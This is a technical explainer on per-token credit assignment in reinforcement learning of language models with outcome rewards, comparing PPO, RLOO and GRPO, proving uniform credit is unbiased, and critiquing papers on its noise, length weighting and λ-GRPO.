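# Uniform per-token credit in outcome-rewarded language model training, and finer alternatives

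## Outcome rewards, advantages and the critic-free update

Large language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, a scoring procedure rates the answers, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rated answers more likely. Often the score is a single number for the whole answer, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The update requires a number for each token in the answer, which may have thousands, and developers commonly use the same number for all of them.

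When a reward arrives only at the end, it is unclear which earlier actions caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A token's credit is the number that multiplies its part of the update, and uniform credit means that every token in a response gets the same number. A response is one complete output that the model samples for a prompt, including any reasoning. Finer methods try to estimate what each token or reasoning step contributed. Some sample extra completions from partial responses, some train a second model to score individual steps, and some update only on tokens where the model was unsure. Uniform credit is very simple and works surprisingly well, so finer methods have to improve on it enough to justify their added computation or complexity.

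The outcome reward is a single score for a finished response. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on language model training, describes how developers compute it. For a mathematics problem, a short program extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known solution. For a programming task, the grader runs unit tests and typically gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Neither procedure checks the reasoning that led to the answer. Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

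### Generation as a sequence of decisions

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual formal description, which treats writing a response as a series of decisions, one per token. The state at time $t$ is the prefix $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, which consists of the prompt $x$ and the tokens generated so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$. Appending it gives the next state, so the only randomness is in which token the model samples. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the outcome reward $R$.

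This holds for a model that reasons on its own. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) points out that it no longer holds when the model calls tools or browses the web, because the environment's replies come between the model's turns and the model may see only part of the environment's state.

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to token $a$ after prefix $s$. The value of a prefix is the expected outcome reward when the current model continues from there:

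$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{the model continues from } s\right].$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a prefix is the probability that a continuation (a new completion from that prefix) ends in a correct answer. This probability depends on both the prefix and the model, so the same half-finished proof can have a higher value for a strong model than for a weak one.

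The advantage of a token is the difference between the expected reward after choosing it and the value of the prefix before the choice. Because the transition is deterministic, this reduces to a difference between two neighbouring values:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $R$ in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ for the final token. A positive advantage means that the token did better than the model's average choice at that prefix. Averaged over everything the model might have written there, in proportion to its probability, the advantage is zero.

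Advantages matter because they appear in the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points in the direction that changes the weights to make token $a_t$ more likely after $s_t$. The sign of the advantage $A(s_t, a_t)$ determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. Each training step samples some responses, uses them to estimate the sum, and updates the weights. The probabilities and their gradients can be computed exactly, so only the value of $A(s_t, a_t)$ remains to be chosen.

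### A three-step example

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, and treat each step as a single action.

1. The model writes an opener, "Hmm" or "Okay", with probability 1/2 each. The opener has no effect on anything that follows.
2. The model picks method A or method B, again with probability 1/2 each. Method A leads to a correct answer with probability 0.9, method B with probability 0.1.
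3. The model carries the method out and reaches an answer, which is right or wrong.

The value of the bare prompt is $\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. It is still 0.5 after the opener, whichever one the model wrote. It is 0.9 or 0.1 after the choice of method, and 1 or 0 at the end. Subtracting each value from the next gives the true advantages.

| What the model writes | Value before | Value after | True advantage |
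|---|---|---|---|
| "Hmm" or "Okay" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Correct execution of A | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Faulty execution of A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Correct execution of B | 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Faulty execution of B | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

A response that picks B and still gets the right answer contains a bad choice (−0.4) and then unusually good work (+0.9). A response that picks A and fails contains a good choice followed by a blunder. Within each response, the three advantages add up to the reward minus 0.5, because the intermediate values cancel. For a correct response through A, $0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$, and for a correct response through B, $0 - 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5$. The outcome reward fixes this total, but alone it doesn't determine how the total divides among the steps.

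Steps like the idle opener also occur in practice. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the advantages of reasoning steps on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps had an advantage at or near zero.

### PPO and the critic

In a real model the values are unknown, so training has to estimate them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, became the standard method for training language models on human feedback. It estimates the values with a second network, the critic $\hat V_\phi$, which has its own weights $\phi$. The critic takes a prefix and outputs a prediction of the final reward. Developers usually start it from a copy of the language model, replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. They train it alongside the model by reducing the squared error between its prediction at each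 prefix and the reward that the response eventually earned.

PPO then converts the critic's predictions into a separate advantage estimate for each token, usually by Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE). With no discounting of later rewards, this is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \hat V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the value after the last token counts as zero. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ only the change in the critic's prediction across one token counts, and a perfect critic would reproduce the last column of the table above. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum collapses to $R - \hat V_\phi(s_t)$, the actual reward minus the prediction before the token. For a correct response through method A, a perfect critic would then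 give 0.5 to the opener, 0.5 to the choice of method and 0.1 to the execution. So even PPO with a flawless critic can pay the opener for a success it had no part in, although over many responses the payments and penalties cancel.

The update itself maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

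in which $\rho_t$ is the probability of the token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The clipping removes any incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band on the strength of one batch. On the first step after sampling, $\rho_t = 1$ and the expression has the same gradient as the plain policy gradient, up to the division by length.

### RLOO and GRPO

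A cheaper way to judge a response is to compare it with other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) adapted to language models from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, samples $G$ responses per prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j,$$

its own reward minus the mean reward of the others. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes out the rest of the procedure: $A_i$ multiplies the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in response $i$, reasoning and final answer alike. The mean of the other rewards estimates the value of the prompt. It is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over repeated sampling equals the true quantity, and because it leaves out $r_i$ it does not depend on the response under judgement. No prefix beyond the prompt gets a value at all.

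Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, makes nearly the same comparison. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give its advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The advantage $A_i$ is indexed only by response, so every token of response $i$ receives the same value, whether it is a comma or the decisive choice of method. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model (the KL penalty). When an implementation applies these token by token, they can change the size of an individual token's update, but neither depends on how the token contributed to the answer.

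The RLOO advantage can be rewritten as $\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \mathrm{mean})$, so GRPO without the division by the standard deviation is RLOO up to a constant factor. The division matters more than this factor because it makes the size of the credit depend on how hard the prompt is. With 0-or-1 rewards and a fraction $p$ of the group correct, each correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ (taking the standard deviation over the group as a whole). In the three-step example, about half the responses succeed, so the credit is close to +1 for every token of a correct response and −1 for every token of a wrong one. If only one response out of 16 is correct, each of its tokens gets about +3.9, while each token of the other 15 gets about −0.26.

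When all the responses in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group produces no gradient apart from the KL penalty. The paper's training procedure therefore collects samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. Such groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, all 16 responses in a group will fail about 85% of the time.

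Uniform credit uses none of the per-step information in the table of true advantages, but the RLOO update still equals the policy gradient on average.

### Why training without a critic spread

The most obvious reason to drop the critic is to save memory. A critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it must be trained too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, counts three sets of weights in memory for PPO (the model, the reference copy and the critic) and two for GRPO. The drawback is that RLOO and GRPO need several responses per prompt to compare. *Back to Basics* acknowledges this for RLOO, and the textbook observes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

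Another reason is that critics are hard to train on long reasoning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote early on, so a partial response gives little basis for predicting the final reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the predictions of PPO's critics directly and found them poor.

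The DeepSeek supplement also compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a small model that activates 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, but came close to matching it at $\lambda = 1$. This may be because, at 0.95, the actual reward reaches a token 100 places before the end with a weight of about 0.006, and almost everything else in that token's advantage comes from the critic's predictions. At 1, the reward keeps its full weight. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the result fits the view that the critic's errors hurt PPO, and there is no sign that finer credit helped. It also means that the case for GRPO was mainly practical, since DeepSeek found a tuned PPO competitive and preferred the method with less to tune and store.

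Uniform credit was evidently good enough to produce a strong reasoning model. Guo and colleagues used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned its reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. They sampled 16 responses per question and used simple rules to check each response's correctness and format. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

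It did so on long responses, too. The length limit in that run was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, the finished R1, a model from January 2025, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, averaged 711 output tokens on the same problems. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, puts single reasoning responses at from about 500 tokens for school arithmetic to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and runs with tool use at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If a run of that length fails, uniform credit gives a wrong tool call on the third turn the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

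## Why identical credit for every token is right on average

Averaged over the responses a model might write, RLOO's uniform credit produces the same update as giving each token its own advantage. The proof takes a few lines, and the same algebra gives the amount of noise uniform credit adds.

### The reward as a sum of advantages

Write $A_t$ for the advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens. As in the three-step example, the intermediate values cancel when we add the advantages up:

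$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = \big(V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(R - V(s_T)\big) = R - V(s_1).$$

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) proves that in any environment where an action fully determines the next state, the reward $R$ equals the average reward $V(s_1)$ plus the variations that the actions caused. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies this identity to language models and treats $R - V(s_1)$ as a total for a training method to distribute among the tokens.

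Suppose the baseline is exactly $V(s_1)$, the value of the prompt. Uniform credit then gives token $t$

$$R - V(s_1) = A_t + \sum_{k<t} A_k + \sum_{k>t} A_k,$$

which is its own advantage plus everyone else's.

### Why the other advantages cancel

Let $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the gradient of the token's log-probability. The token contributes $g_t\,(R - V(s_1))$ to the update, and we can average the three parts of this contribution separately.

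1. **Earlier tokens.** Fix the prefix $s_t$. The advantages of the tokens in it are now constants, and only the choice of $a_t$ is still random. Over that choice, the average of $g_t$ is
$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$
because the probabilities always add up to 1. A constant times something that averages zero also averages zero.
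2. **Later tokens.** Take a later position $k$ and fix the prefix $s_k$, which already includes token $t$. Now $g_t$ is the constant, and $A_k$ averages zero over the choice of $a_k$, as advantages always do. This product averages zero too.
3. **The token itself.** Only $\mathbb{E}[g_t A_t]$ remains. Adding it up over all positions gives the policy gradient.

Any number $b$ that does not depend on the response can replace $V(s_1)$ as the baseline, since the difference is a constant and step 1 removes it. The mean reward of the other responses qualifies, even when the group is small and the mean is a poor estimate of $V(s_1)$.

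The proof also covers models that use tools. Pan and Schölkopf handle random environments by adding a "luck" term for each reply from the environment, which measures how much the reply changed the value relative to what was expected after the action. Luck averages zero given the action, so it drops out in the same way. A search engine that happens to return a useful page therefore adds noise to every token's credit but doesn't bias it.

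The proof shows that the *update* is right on average, which is a weaker claim than that each token's credit is right on average. For a fixed prefix and token, the average uniform credit is $A_t + V(s_t) - V(s_1)$. The extra term, $V(s_t) - V(s_1)$, measures how much the response had already improved or worsened before token $t$. It is the same for every token the model could have chosen there, so it favours none of them.

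### Checking the three-step example

In the example with an idle opener and two methods, the prompt has value 0.5, so every step of a correct response gets +0.5 and every step of a wrong one gets −0.5.

| What the model writes | True advantage | Average uniform credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hmm" or "Okay" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Method B | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Correct execution of A | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
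| Faulty execution of A | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Correct execution of B | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Faulty execution of B | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

"Hmm" precedes a correct answer half the time, so its credits of +0.5 and −0.5 average to 0. Method A succeeds nine times in ten, so its average credit is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

The execution steps look wrong at first. After method A, uniform credit overpays both outcomes by 0.4. To see why this does no harm, suppose a single adjustable number (a logit) sets the probability of executing A correctly, now 0.9. The log-probability gradient with respect to this logit is 0.1 for a correct execution and −0.9 for a faulty one. With uniform credit the average update is

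$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) \times (-0.5) = 0.09,$$

and with the true advantages it is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) \times (-0.9) = 0.09.$$

### The price in noise

The same cancellation makes advantages at different positions uncorrelated, so the variance of the reward is the sum of their variances. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general version, which splits the variance into a part due to actions and a part due to the environment. When a model writes on its own, all of the variance is due to its actions.

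In the example, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The opener contributes none of this variance, the choice of method contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and the execution contributes $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. With uniform credit, every step, including the opener, carries the full 0.25, whereas with exact credit each step would carry only its own share.

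*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the same split for GRPO and labels the other tokens' part "aliased credit". On long responses, the variance of the aliased credit can far exceed that of the token's own part. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual complaint as dilution, in which uniform credit wastes gradient on uninformative tokens and weakens the signal at decisive ones. Li and colleagues write that if only $k$ of $T$ tokens matter, the signal at those tokens shrinks by a factor of $k/T$. That would be true of a method that divided the total credit equally among the tokens, but RLOO gives the total to every token. The decisive tokens get the same average update as they would with exact credit, but with a lower signal-to-noise ratio.

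The harm depends on the update as well as the credit. If each choice in the example has its own logit, exact credit never moves the opener's logit, while uniform credit moves it 0.25 up or down at random in each response. Exact credit moves the method's logit 0.2 towards A in every response. Uniform credit moves it 0.25 towards A nine times in ten and 0.25 towards B one time in ten, which also averages 0.2 towards A.

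At the execution step, by contrast, exact advantages produce the noisier update, because the largest credit falls on the rare outcomes, which also have the largest gradients. Summed over all logits, the variance per response is about 0.10 with uniform credit and 0.06 with exact credit, so the gain from exact credit is modest in such a short response. But a thousand more choices that, like the opener, don't affect the outcome would raise the variance by 62.5 under uniform credit and leave it unchanged under exact credit.

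### Where training code departs from the proof

The proof assumes that the current model wrote the responses, that the baseline for each response doesn't depend on that response, that nothing about a response except its reward affects its weight, and that there is no clipping. In practice, GRPO violates all four assumptions to some degree.

The smallest departure from the true gradient comes from subtracting the group mean, which includes the response's own reward. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, without division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient for a group of $G$ responses is $(G-1)/G$ times the true one. With 16 responses, it is about 6% smaller but has the same direction.

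Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that with 0-or-1 rewards the expected update for a prompt is still the gradient of its success probability $p$, multiplied by a positive factor that depends only on $p$ and the group size. So on average the division changes how much each prompt counts, but not how tokens within a prompt are weighted relative to each other. For very large groups the factor approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as if training maximised $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time then counts five times as much as one it solves half the time. In groups of 16, the factor makes it count about twice as much.

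Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts as a trade-off for equalising the noise between prompts. Ge, Yin and colleagues, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt, and prove faster convergence under an assumption about how the prompts' gradients relate. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to $p$ itself, but note that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all of them.

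Length weighting is more serious. The original GRPO objective divides each response's sum by its number of tokens, so the weight depends on what the model wrote. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, examine opening tokens that several responses in a group share. Each shared token has the same gradient in all of these responses, so its total update is proportional to the weighted sum of their advantages. If all the responses in the group share the opening and have equal weights, this sum is zero. If the weights are one over the length, the sum is generally nonzero, and short correct responses dominate.

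Over many groups, dividing by length has the same effect as replacing the reward with $(R - b)/|y|$. An opener that influences neither correctness nor length still gets no net push, because its alternatives receive the same average credit. A token that tends to lead to shorter correct responses or longer wrong ones does get a net push. With a baseline of 0.5, each token of a wrong answer gets −0.005 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 1,000. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by length, avoids this bias.

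Samples become stale when training takes several update steps on one batch, because from the second step on, the responses come from slightly older weights. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the changed probability of token $t$, and the other tokens' advantages still cancel. But the remaining advantages are those of the older model, at the prefixes it tended to reach. The difference is small as long as the weights have moved only a little.

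Clipping interferes with the cancellation. If earlier steps on the batch have raised the probability of "Hmm" past the upper limit, its credits of +0.5 stop producing any gradient while its credits of −0.5 still count, so they no longer cancel.

Fontana and colleagues find two further complications with AdamW, the standard optimiser. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying all rewards by a constant barely changes training if there is no KL penalty, and the factor of $(G-1)/G$ has almost no practical effect. Its momentum can also carry the weights further past the clipping limit after the gradient there has fallen to zero. Because the rescaling differs from weight to weight, the change in the weights can be wrong on average even when the gradient is right on average.

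### The comparison with supervised learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that uniform credit leaves little of reinforcement learning. They take GRPO's objective, drop the KL penalty and assume that no clipping occurs. The advantage is constant within a response, so it factors out of the sum over tokens. The resulting update raises the log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. They conclude that this is supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples.

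The experiments used two small Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on correct and wrong samples together matched GRPO almost exactly, and accuracy rose to about 65% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger. Results on Countdown varied more, but with two random seeds the differences between GRPO and fine-tuning on correct samples were within the margin of error.

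The algebra is correct, but it does not seem to be an objection, because raising and lowering the log-probability of a model's own fresh samples in proportion to $R - b$ is the policy gradient estimate. Davis and Recht also observe that these updates look like supervised learning, except that the model generates its own training examples. Step 1 of the proof depends on this difference, so the guarantee does not extend to supervised learning on a fixed set of someone else's solutions.

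The fine-tuning variants correspond to different baselines, if we ignore how each one averages its loss. Training on correct samples alone gives credit of 1 or 0 (a baseline of 0), and training on wrong samples alone gives credit of 0 or −1 (a baseline of 1). The combined variant weights both kinds by 0.5, so its credit is $R - 0.5$ (a baseline of 0.5). According to the proof, all three update the model in the same direction on average, so their accuracy should be similar.

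They do differ in noise. The smaller model initially solved 4.5% of Countdown problems. At that rate, the mean squared credit is 0.045 when training on correct samples alone and 0.955 when training on wrong samples alone, about twenty times as much. Training on wrong samples alone did far worse than the other methods on Countdown, even though its update is right on average. Samineni and colleagues left it out of their two-seed GSM8K plots because its results varied widely. Noise may not be the only cause, since repeatedly pushing probabilities down can destabilise a model in other ways.

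When the only reward arrives at the end, the return still to come after each token is $R$ at every position. Uniform credit uses exactly this return, although another of their complaints is that an even split of the final reward ignores it. They also blame uniform credit for responses growing longer during training, but in their own derivation the length preference comes from the division by length. Their Countdown data fit this, since wrong answers grew longer while correct ones stayed about the same. They report no GRPO run without the division, which would have separated the two causes.

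### Credit assignment "failure" and low-rank gradients

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) call uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure" because GRPO cannot distinguish a decisive step from filler within a response. This is true of any one response, but it does not make the expected update wrong. The paper itself contains the argument of step 1 and describes GRPO as exact for a single response without intermediate rewards.

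The paper does claim that GRPO's advantage is biased in tasks with several turns and a reward at each. At a given turn, it differs on average from the true advantage by the rewards already received plus the change in value since the start. But both quantities are fixed before the model acts at that turn, so by step 1 they contribute nothing to the expected gradient. They add noise, and leaving past rewards out of the credit would remove some of it.

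Mishra and colleagues measured how varied the gradients were when they trained Nemotron-4B, an NVIDIA model, on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. They stacked each response's gradient as one row of a matrix and computed the matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. The effective rank was about 2 for every group size. They interpret this as a bottleneck in which each step moves the weights along only two directions.

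The measurement cannot show that uniform credit causes the low effective rank. The matrix has one row per response whatever credit the tokens receive, and the paper includes no run with token-level credit for comparison. For groups of 2, an effective rank of 2 is also the maximum possible. For larger groups, the paper attributes the low rank to responses to the same prompt being similar and so having similar gradients, which could happen with finer credit too. Each update is the sum of the rows, so it is a single direction in any case. Larger groups also learned faster even though the effective rank stayed near 2, so it is doubtful that the rank limited learning.

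## How differences between tokens arise within a batch

The proof averages over every response the model might write. A training step uses only a few hundred or a few thousand responses, but part of the averaging already happens within that batch. All the responses contribute to a single weight update, which can make one token of a response more likely and its neighbour less likely, even though both carry the same credit. This is easiest to see when several responses begin with the same words, but it also happens between tokens that recur in different places.

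### Responses that share an opening

When several responses in a group share their opening tokens, the update depends only on the sum of the credits on each shared token, as we saw in the discussion of length weighting. Giving every copy of the token the average credit would therefore not change the update.

Sullivan (2025), in *GRPO Is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, turns this into a theorem. A process reward model is a model or rule that scores intermediate steps and not only the final answer. For token $t$ of response $i$, let $\lambda$ be the set of responses in the group that are identical up to and including that token, and give the token the credit

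$$\hat A(\lambda) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(r_k : k \in \lambda) - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The mean reward in $\lambda$ is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value, since it averages over sampled completions. Sullivan proves that GRPO with these step credits has the same loss as GRPO with uniform credit.

The theorem applies only when the loss divides by the total number of tokens in the group, rather than by each response's length, and training makes a single update per batch, so that clipping never takes effect.

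Sullivan illustrates the theorem with a group of six responses. Responses 1 and 2 share an opening. Responses 3, 4 and 5 share their first four tokens, and responses 4 and 5 share two more. Response 6 has nothing in common with the others. Response 3 earns a reward of 1, responses 4 and 5 earn 0, and the rest earn 0.5, so the group's mean is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 0.38.

| Tokens | Mean reward of the responses containing them | Step credit |
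|---|---|---|
| Opening of 1 and 2 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| First four tokens of 3, 4 and 5 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Next two tokens of 4 and 5 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Remainder of 3 | 1 | +1.55 |
| Remainders of 4 and 5 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Remainders of 1 and 2, and all of 6 | 0.5 | +0.22 |

Under uniform credit, every token of response 3 gets +1.55 and every token of responses 4 and 5 gets −1.11. On the four opening tokens that all three share, these add up to about −0.66, an average of −0.22 per response. The update lowers the probability of those tokens, even though they begin the best response in the group, because the three responses that share them scored below the group average overall.

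The theorem rewrites the gradient that GRPO already computes, so it adds no information. The step credits differ from true advantages because they compare each step with the group's mean rather than with the value just before the step. When responses 4 and 5 diverge from response 3, the estimated value falls from 0.33 to 0. On the scale used for step credits, that is a change of −0.89, but the step credit is −1.11. The difference is the term $V(s_t) - V(s_1)$ from the previous section.

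Once a response has diverged from all the others, $\lambda$ contains only that response and the step credit is the ordinary uniform credit, so the theorem is trivial for everything after the last shared token. To find out how often responses overlap, Sullivan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics problems, with up to 4,096 tokens per response. Only 12 of the 6,700 groups of 6 responses had no partial overlap, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some.

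This criterion is easy to meet, since only two of the six responses need to share a first token. Long overlaps are much rarer. If two responses had a 95% chance of agreeing at each token, they would be identical after 20 tokens about 36% of the time, but after 200 tokens less than once in 25,000 pairs. But Sullivan found that the shared proportion rose sharply as accuracy levelled off, and links this to the model's falling entropy (how spread out its next-token probabilities are). So the overlap is largest when the model has become repetitive and has less left to learn.

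### Correcting for the number of copies

Sullivan considers it a defect that the update scales with the number of copies. In the example, three responses share the opening, so the update pushes it down three times as hard as one copy would. The proposed correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term in the loss by the number of responses in $\lambda$. The opening then gets −0.22 in total, so it still becomes less likely, and Sullivan acknowledges that the correction only softens this effect.

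The factor is probably not a defect. The opening gets three pushes because the model wrote it three times, and the policy gradient weights each choice by how often the model makes it. The cancellation in the proof depends on this weighting. Suppose the model chooses between two equivalent wordings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, after a prefix that is doing better than average. Ordinary GRPO favours neither on average. If three responses pass through this prefix, λ-GRPO counts each wording once if it appears at all, which happens 99.9% of the time for the common wording and 27% of the time for the rare one. This gives the rare wording more weight than its probability warrants, so the average update moves towards it. After a worse-than-average prefix, the update moves away from it. This may help preserve variety among good responses, but the average update is no longer the gradient of expected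 reward.

Sullivan compared λ-GRPO with GRPO by training the Qwen model and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with groups of six, with and without a KL penalty. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. On average, its validation accuracy peaked more than 10% higher than GRPO's and reached that peak in less than half as many steps. Detecting the overlaps takes almost no extra computation.

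| Model | KL penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | none | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1B | none | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama, 1B | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The scores are average percentages over five benchmarks. The largest gain came in the setting where ordinary GRPO left the model worse than it was before training, so the baseline was weak. The margins of error on the two smallest benchmarks are also wide, at 6 to 9 percentage points for the Qwen model. These results suggest that λ-GRPO can stabilise training of small models, but they don't show that long overlaps supply useful step-level credit.

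### Why a token can move against its own credit

Tokens don't need identical prefixes to affect each other. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, work out how the other tokens in a batch change the probability of a given token $j$. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of its log-probability, $A_j$ its credit, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ the step size. A plain gradient step changes the weights by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k g_k$. For a small step, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by the product of $g_j$ with this vector:

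$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\, (g_j \cdot g_k)\right).$$

The self term, $A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2$, always has the same sign as the token's own credit. The sum couples the token with every other token in the batch, and it can outweigh the self term. The extreme case is when responses share an opening, because $g_j$ and $g_k$ are then equal for matching tokens.

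Gradients over all the weights are expensive to compare, so Cheng and colleagues use only the model's last layer, which converts an internal vector $h$ (the model's summary of the prefix) into next-token probabilities. For this layer,

$$g_j \cdot g_k = (h_j \cdot h_k)\,(r_j \cdot r_k),$$

where $r_j$ has one entry per word in the vocabulary: 1 minus its probability for the token the model chose, and minus its probability for every other token. If both positions contain the same token $o$, then

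$$r_j \cdot r_k = \big(1-\pi_j(o)\big)\big(1-\pi_k(o)\big) + \sum_{v \ne o} \pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v).$$

Cheng and colleagues keep only the first product, which is enough to show the pattern. If the same token had a probability of 0.3 in both places, this product is 0.49. At a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.0001, because the token could hardly become more likely. For two different tokens, $r_j \cdot r_k$ is usually close to zero, since the model seldom assigns either one much probability in the other's place. Measurements on sampled tokens confirmed that coupling is strongest between identical tokens generated with low confidence.

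Competing choices at the same point are an important exception. In the three-step example, the model picks method A or method B with probability 1/2 each, which gives $r_A \cdot r_B = -0.5$, so raising the probability of one method lowers the probability of the other.

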